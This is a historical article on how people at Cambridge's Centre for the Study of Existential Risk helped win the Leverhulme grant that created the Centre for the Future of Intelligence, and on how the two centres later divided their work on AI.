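# How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped create the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

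## CSER and its work on AI before the Leverhulme bid

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012 to study threats to the survival of humanity, above all those from new technology. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a younger Cambridge centre that works only on artificial intelligence (AI). The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, agreed in December 2015 to fund CFI for ten years, and the centre opened in October 2016. People at CSER did much of the work on the proposal. The most important here are Price, who led the bid, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a geneticist by training who became CSER's first executive director.

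CSER uses "existential risk" to mean a risk that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, according to *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh each gave their own definition in interviews with the journalist Richard Sergay that seem to date from 2017. In Sergay's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh required that the threat either wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish. Price also counted a disaster that set people back to the dark ages, and did not require the damage to be permanent. The difference seems to have mattered little, because Price wanted researchers to work freely on both existential and merely catastrophic risks. He still thought the extreme cases deserved separate attention, for a reason he took from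 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. A disease that killed 98 per cent of people may seem nearly as bad as one that killed everybody, but the death of the last 2 per cent would also prevent all later generations from existing.

### From a taxi to a centre

Price took up Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professorship of Philosophy in October 2011. He had been a doctoral student at Cambridge in the late 1970s and came back from the University of Sydney, where he had directed the Centre for Time. His best-known books were about time and truth. He gave his fullest account of his move into technological risk in September 2020, as he retired from the chair, in the Faculty of Philosophy's newsletter, *Philosophy at Cambridge*.

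In the summer of 2011, a few months before the move, Price attended a conference that began on a cruise ship in Norway and went on to Copenhagen. There he shared a taxi with Tallinn, whom he knew only from the opening introductions as one of the founders of Skype. When Price asked what he did these days, Tallinn said he invested in young companies but spent much of his time getting others to think about "AI risk". By this he meant that machine intelligence might far exceed human intelligence, perhaps soon, and perhaps quickly once machines could improve themselves, and that this might be bad for people. Price had heard such ideas before, but he had not met anyone who took them so seriously, least of all someone with Tallinn's standing in the computer industry. Two weeks later, Price passed through Tallinn's home city on his way from Helsinki to England, and they continued the conversation.

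By then Price had thought of Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had written for years about the dangers of modern technology. Rees was also Master of Trinity College, where Price was about to become a fellow. Price wondered whether he could bring Rees and Tallinn together. With Rees's encouragement, he brought Tallinn to Cambridge to give a public lecture, and by the summer of 2012 the three were working to establish a centre and had already chosen its name. They decided to concentrate on new technologies because the risks might be higher than those from asteroids and giant volcanoes, which are low, constant and fairly well understood. The technological risks were also changing quickly and had attracted hardly any research.

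Price recalled that the lecture's organisers had doubted whether the topic was serious enough for their distinguished lecture series, and that some had found it "too flaky".

Price wrote all this nine years after the taxi ride, but earlier sources support the main points. He had told the taxi story in print by January 2013, in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), where he added that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. The worry about seeming flaky also predates the 2020 account. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that Price told the science writer Sophie Hebden that he and his colleagues had deliberately filled CSER's advisory board with highly respected people to counter that impression. Sources differ slightly on when CSER began. Price traced its existence, at least online, to the launch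 of its website in June 2012, while the University of Cambridge gives November 2012, the month of the public launch.

### Seed money and a borrowed manager

When the founders announced CSER, they had neither premises nor long-term funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh said so nine months later in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2013), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

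Ó hÉigeartaigh was not yet a Cambridge employee. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he moved into research management at Oxford in September 2011 and received his doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin in 2012. At Oxford he ran a programme on the impacts of future technology and acted as a deputy director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. After the November launch Price approached FHI about joint grant applications, and by August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh was also CSER's acting manager, doing much of the daily work of building the centre. A donation from Tallinn compensated FHI for part of his time, and FHI used the money to hire part-time help. He became CSER's executive director in October 2014 but kept his FHI post until April 2015, when his employment at Cambridge began. FHI did not object to the arrangement because it regarded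 a second centre in the field as a matter of the highest priority.

Tallinn's donation, for which Ó hÉigeartaigh gave no figure, covered lectures, workshops, publicity and time spent writing grant applications. CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, acted as host and gave logistical support. CSER would need a large grant to fund a research team.

CSER first sought a large grant in January 2013, when it and FHI asked the European Research Council to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year programme under Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The application passed two rounds but failed in the last. In comments under a second version of the post, on the online forum LessWrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that an application to the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council had also ranked highly but received no money.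 He called the European bid a long shot because the applicants wanted a great deal of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. When a reader asked why the founders did not pay for the centre themselves, he replied that Price and Rees were not wealthy enough and that Tallinn was already supporting several similar organisations. He also thought that money from respected academic funders would make CSER look more reputable than money from its own organisers.

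Two more private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then paid for another year of events, networking and fundraising, as CSER announced in its *CSER funding update*. But in April 2015 Hebden wrote that the centre "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place". It consisted of a network of advisers and a programme of meetings, only some of which were about AI. CSER held workshops with German officials on biotechnology and other risks, and it opened a seminar series in early 2015 with a debate about experiments that make bird flu spread between mammals. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London and one of CSER's advisers, gave the second seminar, on AI, on 20 February.

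### The Puerto Rico conference

CSER's most visible contribution on AI before the bid was to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston organisation in which Tallinn was also active, brought together leading AI researchers from universities and companies with economists, lawyers and ethicists to look for research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. FLI explained in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) that it kept the press out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission so that people would talk candidly. The sessions covered topics from automation and jobs to legal liability for self-driving cars. They also covered how and when researchers might create human-level AI, and whether the "intelligence explosion", the idea that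 had worried Tallinn in 2011, was science or fiction.

Sources disagree on how much of the event CSER organised. Price wrote in 2020 that CSER and FLI organised it together, and CSER had already called itself a co-organiser in its notice for the *CSER seminar February 20th*. A Cambridge blog post, CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, named both bodies as organisers and Tallinn as the funder. FLI published almost the same text on 1 February 2015 under Ó hÉigeartaigh's name, as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), but that version names FLI as the only organiser and credits the funding to both FLI and Tallinn. FLI's conference page thanks CSER for "funding and organizational support", but neither the scientific committee nor the list of local organisers includes Ó hÉigeartaigh or any of CSER's founders. Most likely, FLI ran the conference with real help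 from CSER, and both could claim a connection to Tallinn.

The guest list mattered more for the later bid than the credits did. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended, as did the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. So did the three academics who would later lead CFI's partner groups: Bostrom, Shanahan and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell gave the opening talk on the long-term future of AI. Bostrom spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Shanahan sat on its panel. The guests disagreed about how soon human-level AI might arrive. Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science who also advised CSER, thought it unlikely in this century or the next, as Price later told Sergay.

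An open letter and a list of research priorities followed. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), argued that AI was advancing steadily and its effects on society would grow, so it was important to study how to reap the benefits and avoid the pitfalls. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, when CSER published its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories included all three of CSER's founders and four of its advisers: Boden, Shanahan, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter eventually received more than 11,000 signatures. The research priorities covered legal and economic problems as well as technical ones, so they set an agenda for several disciplines.

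Price told Hebden that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". Price was not a neutral judge, and his colleague Ó hÉigeartaigh gave another explanation in a post on the conference. He attributed the timing of the growing concern to deep learning and other statistical methods, which had brought rapid progress on problems such as speech and image recognition. Effects that had seemed far away suddenly looked pressing. CSER had chosen its subject before that happened, and by 2015 it already had a circle of people to call on.

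### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The conference also led to a $10 million gift from Musk for a worldwide programme of AI safety research grants, which FLI administered. The largest grant in the first round went to a joint project of FHI and CSER. The project's name varies between documents, but most of those involved came to call it the Strategic AI Research Centre (SAIRC). Oxford's announcement on 1 July 2015, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015), put the grant at £1 million and named Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, as its sources. FLI put it at $1.5 million, which is about the same sum. Nearly 300 applicants had competed for a total of almost $7 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*.

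SAIRC's subject was policy for AI systems that might one day exceed human abilities in most fields. The applicants argued that governments had often made policy for earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after the technology was in use. They said this would be too late for superintelligent machines, because a safety strategy might take decades to put in place. The new centre would therefore work out and test policies for governments and companies in advance.

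CSER named Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh as joint leaders of SAIRC in its *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), but FLI recommended the grant to Bostrom alone, and Kumar names him as the director in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016). The early results also came mostly from Oxford. Kumar lists a paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development, a draft by the FHI philosopher Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and workshops at Oxford. The only work she credits to Cambridge is setting up CFI, which she expected to extend SAIRC's reach over the next decade. SAIRC won its grant only in mid-2015, so it ran alongside the Leverhulme bid and could not have supplied finished research to support it.

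### CSER's position in 2015

CSER had unusually good connections for a centre of its size when it came to the bid. Hawking, Boden and Dasgupta were on its board, Rees and Price held senior positions in Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had inside knowledge of FHI. He and Price had also written a case study on existential risk for the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report of 2014, which gave them some standing with policymakers. CSER's research agenda was strong but only partly its own, since FLI had as much claim to the Puerto Rico priorities as anyone and CSER shared the SAIRC plan equally with FHI. CSER also had experience of bidding for funds. Ó hÉigeartaigh had written that the failed applications of 2013 would provide good material for later ones, and by about 2015 he could claim to have led successful bids worth more than £6 million for CSER, FHI and related projects.

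Permanent support was harder to get. He told Hebden that people imagine a university simply gives money to a centre with famous names attached, but "that's not what happens". In the spring of 2015 he had funds for three postdoctoral researchers, none of whom had started, and in September CSER had one researcher. Larger grants arrived that year, including one from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and the team grew to eight by August 2016. But most of the grants did not allow CSER to hire the administrators and project managers it needed, and all of them had end dates. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in his *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) that without new money the centre's funding would run out in September 2018.

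## How the bid was made and won

CSER still lacked long-term funding in December 2014, when the Leverhulme Trust announced a competition to set up new research centres at British universities. Each winner would receive up to £10 million over ten years. In its January newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) said it wanted bold, "disruptive" thinking that would change a field and transform the understanding of a subject important to contemporary societies. It expected each centre to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in new combinations, and to be capable of winning international recognition. The Trust added that it had a reputation for supporting curiosity-driven research that was "perhaps somewhat higher risk".

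These terms suited CSER better than those of the funders it had tried before. Ó hÉigeartaigh had seen CSER's unconventional subject as a handicap in its 2013 European application, but an unusual subject could help a bid in the Leverhulme competition. Price wrote in the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's newsletter in 2020 that the call "seemed perfect for us". He remembered the Trust asking for ideas that might make a difference to the future of humanity. The Trust had actually written about contemporary societies, so Price may have been reading his own proposal into the call.

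Price also seems to have misremembered the date. He wrote that the Trust announced the competition in the week after the Puerto Rico conference, which ended on 5 January 2015. *Picking Winners* (2015), an article by a research manager at another British university, dates the announcement to 10 December 2014. The manager had run that university's response to the scheme and published the article in March 2015, so the earlier date is much more reliable than Price's recollection more than five years later. Price may have remembered when the news reached him.

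The Trust announced the competition about three weeks before the conference, so the conference could not have prompted it. The conference may still have helped the bid, because it brought Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh together with all three of their future partners. Nobody has said whether they discussed the competition there.

### Selection inside the universities

The Trust allowed each university to lead only one bid, so a group proposing a centre had to beat other groups at its own university before the Trust would consider its proposal.

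*Picking Winners* describes how this worked. The research office advertised the scheme and gave academics a month and a half to submit three-page outlines. Many were unsure what the Trust wanted. One asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, and when the manager who wrote the account telephoned the Trust to find out, the staff were surprised that anybody needed to ask. They meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people thought and worked. The guidelines also required a realistic plan for a centre so new that it had no equivalent anywhere in the world.

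Ten groups submitted outlines. A panel drawn from several faculties found it hard to choose between them because the proposals were good and had so little in common. The manager wrote to congratulate the winning group and console the other nine, and the university began developing the winning outline into a full bid. The manager resented doing the Trust's work for it but was glad that the competition had produced ten new collaborations.

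Other universities made similar arrangements. The Oxford University Medical Sciences Division's *2015 february newsletter* (2015) gave researchers an internal deadline for the Leverhulme call. For the 2017 round, the University of Kent's research office explained in *Leverhulme Research Centres* (2017) that it would have to hold an internal competition because only one application was allowed.

Cambridge could send the Trust only one proposal, so it must have chosen Price's internally, but no public record of that selection in 2015 seems to exist. The nearest thing is *Restricted Call*, in which C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, advertised a later round of the same scheme, but it has no information about 2015. Price very probably had rivals, given the £10 million available and the size of the university, but their names and number are unknown, as are the judges and their reasons.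 If Cambridge kept to a similar timetable to the manager's university, it chose his proposal in the first months of 2015.

The limit applied only to lead applicants, so a university could submit its own bid and also join another's. Oxford could therefore join the Cambridge proposal. FHI was older than CSER and had done more work on AI, but to lead a bid it would have had to win Oxford's internal selection. It is not known whether FHI tried to do so.

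### The proposal

Neither the Trust nor the university appears to have published the application, so this account of it relies on announcements made after it won. The fullest is Ó hÉigeartaigh's *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), which FLI published on its website. Price was to be the director and Zoubin Ghahramani his deputy. Ghahramani was Cambridge's professor of information engineering and specialised in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data.

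The centre would be based in Cambridge, with three partner groups, or "spokes", led by Bostrom at Oxford, Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at Berkeley. The Oxford spoke involved both FHI and its parent organisation, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). The centre would work closely with CSER and SAIRC but be independent of both. It would start from the Puerto Rico research priorities and cover a wider range of questions about AI than CSER did.

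This design fitted the competition well. Academics at the manager's university had asked whether the Trust would want international partners and whether it would favour a hub with spokes. The Cambridge proposal had both. The Trust also wanted a mixture of disciplines, and the proposal put a philosopher and an engineer in charge, with social scientists and cognitive scientists to join them.

Novelty was probably the hardest condition to meet. The Oxford Martin School was already describing FHI as the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people, so a reviewer could fairly have asked why Britain needed another. Because the applicants had made FHI a partner and widened the subject, they could reasonably answer that the new centre would connect the existing groups and do things that none of them did alone. This is a guess about the Trust's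 thinking, since it gave no reasons for its choice in its newsletters.

### Who developed the proposal

The announcements appear to disagree about where the proposal came from. The University of Cambridge's press release, which its Department of Engineering reprinted as *The future of intelligence*, described a proposal "developed with" Ó hÉigeartaigh. In his introduction to the release on FLI's site, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the proposal "was developed at CSER". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used almost the same sentence in its own notice that day, but wrote "at CSER and CRASSH".

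*Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Price's college, Trinity College, Cambridge, says that both CRASSH and CSER "played pivotal roles" in the proposal. About five years later, the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*, a profile written for Price's retirement, emphasised his own role. It says he led "a group that won funding of £10m" and attributes the new centre to his interest in AI.

These statements can all be true. Price led the group, Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop the proposal, and the work took place at CSER with help from CRASSH. The statements differ mostly because of who wrote them and for whom. FLI's readers knew CSER and had little reason to know CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, though the full press release below Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction did thank it. The Oxford Martin School did not mention CSER and quoted Bostrom calling his own institute a "world-leading pioneer".

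Price's documented role was to lead. He was the director from the start, and the Trust named only him alongside the centre when it listed the winners. He also spoke for the whole collaboration in the press release. His account in the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's newsletter adds little about how the bid was written. He used "we" throughout and called it "a long process". Almost a year passed between the Trust's announcement and the award.

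The evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh is narrower but more specific. He is the only person the university named as having developed the proposal. He also explained the centre's aims in the press release and set out its recruitment plans on FLI's site, so he clearly knew the project in detail. At least one other university had chosen its candidate by the time he moved from Oxford's payroll to Cambridge's in April 2015, so he may well have started on the bid while Oxford still employed him.

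None of this shows who wrote which pages or who recruited which partner. Most likely, Price supplied the leadership and academic standing while Ó hÉigeartaigh did much of the detailed work, as he had for CSER's earlier applications. Ghahramani's part is even less clear, because the announcements name him as deputy director but don't describe any contribution to the writing.

CRASSH's help was evidently important, but its exact nature is uncertain. It already hosted CSER, and the university named it as a supporter of the new centre. Price said in the press release that such an ambitious proposal "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise". He was speaking about the difficulty of combining four universities and many disciplines, so CRASSH probably helped put the collaboration together. But people tend to be generous when they thank supporters in a press release, and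 no one listed what CRASSH's staff had done.

### The award

Cambridge announced the award on 3 December 2015. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) named four winners in its next January newsletter, each with funding of up to £10 million over ten years:

| Centre | Director | University |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Intelligence | Huw Price | Cambridge |
| Forensic Science | Sue Black | Dundee |
| Functional Materials Design | Andrew Cooper | Liverpool |
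| Climate Change Mitigation | David Beerling | Sheffield |

The Trust expected CFI to develop a new interdisciplinary field on the long-term impacts of AI. It also chose three other centres. Black's was to overhaul forensic science, Cooper's would combine chemistry with advanced computing to design new materials, and Beerling's would tackle climate change. All four universities won the same terms, though Cambridge called its grant "unprecedented". Together the centres could receive £40 million, more than half of the £70 million that the Trust's board awarded at its last meeting of 2015. In a statement published by Trinity College, Cambridge, the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, called the centres a major investment at a time when money for scholarly research was scarce.

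The Trust gave the grant to the University of Cambridge for a new centre, although people sometimes describe it as an award to CSER. CSER could not use the money to pay for its own work. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that CSER's money was running out, which would have made no sense if it had just received £10 million.

The Leverhulme Trust promised CFI support for ten years. The grant was not an endowment, which a university invests, spending only the returns so that the money can last indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote at the time that the centre would try to add longer-lasting funding. The announcements by CSER and FLI both mistakenly call the funder the Leverhulme "Foundation".

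Some of the money also went to Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that the Oxford researchers "won part of a grant" from the Trust for the new centre. It does not give the amount, but it lists £1.4 million in total new funding pledges for the year. If that total included the Leverhulme money, Oxford's share was at most £1.4 million.

The partners planned to spend much of the grant on people. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdoctoral posts in several disciplines, at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, Berkeley and elsewhere. The centre would first look for an executive director to start in October 2016, and most of the research posts would probably begin in April 2017. The philosopher Stephen Cave became the executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the length of the grant was one of its greatest benefits, because talented researchers could now expect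 to make lasting careers in the field. CSER had not been able to offer that with its shorter grants.

### The launch in October 2016

CFI opened shortly before its official launch. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* reported that it had opened on a Monday and was already looking for doctoral students to study values and intelligence. The formal launch took place on Wednesday 19 October 2016 in the David Attenborough Building in central Cambridge. By then the centre was based in the university's School of Arts and Humanities, according to the school's *Ambitious new centre launches at University of Cambridge* (2016).

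Hawking and Boden, who both advised CSER, spoke at the launch. Boden had also joined CFI's advisory board. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* reported their speeches, which showed how differently the centre's supporters saw AI. Hawking argued that there was no deep difference between what a brain and a computer could achieve, so computers could in theory exceed human intelligence. He hoped AI would help end disease and poverty, but feared it might one day develop a will that conflicted with ours. Boden was more concerned about AI's limitations, which she said would create grave dangers if people used the technology uncritically.

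The centre planned seven projects for its first phase, which would last three years. The University of Cambridge named four of them and Business Insider listed six from the centre's new website. Three titles appear on both lists, so together they give all seven:

- Value alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want
- Science, value and the future of intelligence
- Kinds of intelligence
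- Policy and responsible innovation
- Autonomous weapons and the prospects for regulating them
- AI systems as agents and persons
- Trust and transparency

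## How the two centres divided the work on AI

CSER already worked on AI when Cambridge announced CFI, so the new centre needed a different role, which Ó hÉigeartaigh described that day. CSER's work on AI concentrated on catastrophic risk and on superintelligence, meaning machines much more intelligent than people. CFI would also focus on the safe and beneficial development of AI, but with a "broader remit". It would study some near-term problems, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and the opportunities and challenges that would follow if machines surpassed human intelligence later this century.

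CFI's remit covered the long term as well as the present, so the two centres did not divide the subject by leaving the distant future to CSER and the present to CFI. CSER also continued to work on AI. According to the same announcement, it would hire a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy the following spring.

Price wrote in the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's newsletter in 2020 that CFI was narrower than CSER because it dealt only with AI, but broader because it did not deal only with risks. He argued that even if people could manage the risks safely, AI would still present many challenges, and the best outcomes would not "magically fall into our laps". Price was writing in retrospect, but his account agrees with what Ó hÉigeartaigh had written before CFI existed. In both accounts, catastrophic risk from AI was a subject for both centres, with CSER studying it alongside other catastrophes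 and CFI alongside other questions about AI.

### The projects

CFI's choice of projects mostly followed this plan. Of the six that Business Insider listed when the centre opened, value alignment was the closest to CSER's work, because a very capable machine pursuing the wrong goal is a standard example of catastrophic AI risk. It is also close to what had worried Tallinn in 2011. The project on policy and responsible innovation overlapped with CSER's work too, and was close to that of SAIRC, the Oxford–Cambridge collaboration on AI policy.

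Autonomous weapons are harder to assign to one centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave them as an example of how CFI's work would go beyond CSER's, but CSER counted warfare among the risks it investigated. Such weapons might be an existential risk if they helped to start a major war, but not if they only killed the wrong people in one battle.

The other three projects were mostly outside CSER's remit. Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, asked Cave, CFI's executive director, about the project on kinds of intelligence. Cave said people had long defined intelligence as something human-like, and scholars had only recently accepted that crows and octopuses might have very different kinds. Cave added that AI was now producing more kinds, and that even the first pocket calculator did arithmetic differently from a person, far better and without occasional slips. Cave wanted to understand "all the different ways of being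 clever", including how a system could be excellent at one kind of reasoning and terrible at another.

He thought this mattered because Western philosophers had often argued that the intelligent should rule, so calling something intelligent affects who gets power, rights and responsibilities. The project on AI systems as agents and persons took up a closely related question, and neither project depends on AI being dangerous. The title of the third, on science, value and the future of intelligence, reveals little about its content but does not suggest a study of catastrophe. The same is true of the seventh opening project, on trust and transparency.

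CFI later had ten projects. Price reported the number in a newsletter of the European Philosophy of Science Association, written after the launch and before he retired from his chair in 2020. He gave four examples instead of a full list:

- how to align AI reliably with human values
- how to make machine-learning systems fair, trustworthy and interpretable, so that people can understand their decisions
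- AI and democracy
- the narratives that people bring to their thinking about AI

Only the first was clearly within CSER's subject. Interpretability might help researchers detect dangerous behaviour, but fairness is a different concern. Democracy and narratives were not among the opening projects, and Price placed both mainly in the social sciences and humanities. If his examples are typical, CFI's work moved away from CSER's subject. He also wanted the projects to form the "root structure" of a new research community. Most of them spanned more than one institution or had outside partners, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher.

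CSER's publications also suggest that the centres divided the work this way. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a CSER project on "extreme technological risk", and its grant page summarises eight publications. Only one is plainly about AI. Others deal with biological engineering, biotechnology patents, and methods for estimating how likely an existential catastrophe is.

### Separate organisations and separate money

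The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called CFI a "stand-alone centre" from the start. Each had its own executive director and staff. Outsiders also dealt with them separately. When the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning held a session on technology, two of the four witnesses were Simon Beard from CSER and Cave from CFI.

The centres also had separate grants, although Price led both. He was the named director of the Templeton project, which began two months before Cambridge announced CFI.

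| | CSER's Templeton grant | CFI's Leverhulme grant |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2,744,668 | about $15 million (£10 million) |
| Length | October 2015 to September 2018 | ten years |
| Average per year | about $0.9 million | about $1.5 million |

CFI's Leverhulme grant was more than five times as large as CSER's Templeton grant in total, but only about 1.6 times as large per year. Even the yearly comparison probably exaggerates how much more money CFI had in Cambridge, because CFI had partners at three other universities, part of the Leverhulme money went to Oxford, and CSER had other income besides the Templeton grant. The dollar figure for CFI's grant also depends on the December 2015 exchange rate.

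The length of the grant probably made more difference than the yearly sum. CSER had one researcher in September 2015, a month before its three-year Templeton grant began, so it had to recruit a team while the grant was running. Anyone who joined a year late could expect at most two years' work. CFI could spend more than a year looking for a director and researchers and still have most of its money left. Its first set of projects was due to last three years, as long as the whole Templeton grant. After that, it could drop some projects and start others without also having to find money to keep the centre open.

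Long funding also made it easier to build up teaching, since a university can hardly offer a course if the people who teach it may be gone before the students finish. By November 2023 CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year and the centre had just launched a second degree, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Still, CSER survived on shorter grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected its money to run out in 2018, but Price counted almost twenty researchers there in 2020.

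### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

On 21 November 2023, eight years after people at CSER had helped to create CFI, the University of Cambridge put both centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute also included a third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI technology itself. Cave, a philosopher from CFI, became the institute's first director.

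The Institute for Technology and Humanity kept CSER and CFI as separate centres. In August 2026 it still described itself as "home to three" research centres and listed one address for them, 16 Mill Lane in Cambridge. Its *People* page lists Sonja Amadae as director of CSER, Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI, and Cave as both academic director of CFI and co-director of the institute. The page labels most researchers by centre. The centres share some administration, including an institute manager.

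Their remits have changed little since 2015. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* describes CSER's subject, which is still existential risk, and mentions "emerging technologies" without singling out AI. CFI studies how to make AI broadly beneficial. Its topics include algorithmic transparency, consciousness, discrimination, democracy and the natural environment. They also include automated warfare and the long-term impact of AI, so the original overlap with CSER remains.

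CSER's interests range widely. For example, its director in 2023, the historian Matthew Connelly, was planning a book on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements. He came to think about AI partly through nuclear history, because he thought secrecy about the early development of nuclear weapons held lessons for AI.

### The loss of the Oxford spoke

CFI began with three spokes, at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley, but by September 2025 its *About the project* page no longer listed Oxford. Its staff page also referred to "two spokes" that November, and neither page gave a reason for the change.

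The obvious explanation is the closure of FHI, whose director, Bostrom, had led the Oxford group. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes a slow decline. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020, many researchers left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there, mentions CFI as one of the projects that linked FHI to AI engineering and policy, but he does not say when or why the link ended.

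FHI's closure probably explains why Oxford is missing in 2025, but it may not be the only reason. The partnership could have lapsed earlier, during the hiring freeze, or its share of the grant could have run out. The Oxford Martin School, which was also part of the original arrangement, did not close with FHI, so Oxford could have kept a spoke. A web page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy still listed the school as a partner in August 2026. But the page repeats Price's description from his European newsletter article almost word for word, so it is more likely to be out of date than to show that the partnership survived.

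### Funding after ten years

CFI reached its tenth anniversary in October 2026. According to its website, the Leverhulme Trust was still funding it in September 2025. A year later, the University of Cambridge's fundraising page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* did not mention money from the Trust. The page invited donations from philanthropists and companies so that the centre would have "the resources needed" for its research.

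The Leverhulme money may still be supporting CFI if the Trust paid the grant on a different timetable or the centre spent it slowly. But there is no mention on these pages of a renewal or another core grant of similar size, and the appeal suggests that the centre needs new income.

CFI has other support. Its staff page lists a fellow paid by UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, and a research fellow whose post it shares with the University of Bonn. It also lists several university teaching posts, which probably depend more on the master's courses than on the Trust. The amount each source contributes is not public. There is no clear sign that CFI has found the longer-lasting funding Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped for, at least on the scale of the original award.

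### One centre or two

Price's main argument for CFI was that AI needed a new community drawn from many disciplines. Cave made the same case to Armstrong, saying that the question of AI's impact belonged to no single discipline, so computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists first had to learn how to talk to one another. Neither man said that CSER could not have brought these disciplines together, but many of the people CFI wanted worked on subjects such as fairness or democracy, and a centre for existential risk would have been an odd place for them.

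A separate centre could also keep some distance from extinction scenarios. Cave told Armstrong that he did not lie awake worrying about robots with machine guns. He thought a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops was as big a risk as the technology itself, because it could stop people from enjoying AI's benefits. He also worried that people would lose their skills and have no meaningful work. These priorities differ from CSER's, though Cave did not present them as a reason for having two centres. By 2023 he was also stressing the need to think in advance about AI's worst cases.

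Sandberg gives a reason to tolerate some overlap. He says FHI and CSER, which he calls "sibling institutes", each benefited from the other's different approach to similar questions. CSER likewise calls CFI its "sister organisation". But Sandberg was writing about centres at two universities, Oxford and Cambridge. His argument is weaker for two centres at the same university, which could have put researchers with different approaches in one building without creating a second centre.

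Direct complaints about duplication are hard to find. Cambridge's 2023 case for the joint institute comes closest. Cave welcomed having the development of technology and its ethics "under one umbrella", and Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, said the centres could now "integrate" even more. Both were promoting the institute, and neither said the earlier arrangement had wasted money or effort. But their remarks suggest that keeping the centres separate had made some cooperation harder.

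There is better evidence that the arrangement confused people. In 2015 Chace, who writes a blog on AI, welcomed the £10 million as a grant to CSER, although he then explained that it would fund a new centre. The two centres also still share responsibility for catastrophic AI risk. AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the long-term and extreme effects of AI, belongs to both.

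## People and projects shared by the two centres

The two centres had leaders in common before they ran a joint programme. Price was still directing CSER's Templeton project when he became CFI's academic director at its 2016 launch, so he led work at both centres until the Templeton grant ended about two years later. He remained academic director until October 2021, a year after he retired from his professorship, and stayed involved as chair of CFI's strategy group, according to CFI.

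Ó hÉigeartaigh's ties to both centres lasted longer. He was still CSER's executive director around the start of 2019, when CSER announced a paper he had written with Cave. Catherine Rhodes had succeeded him by September 2020. Both centres employed him directly at about that time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study of CFI for the UK's 2021 research assessment. He ran CSER again, as acting director, from 2021 to 2023, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*.

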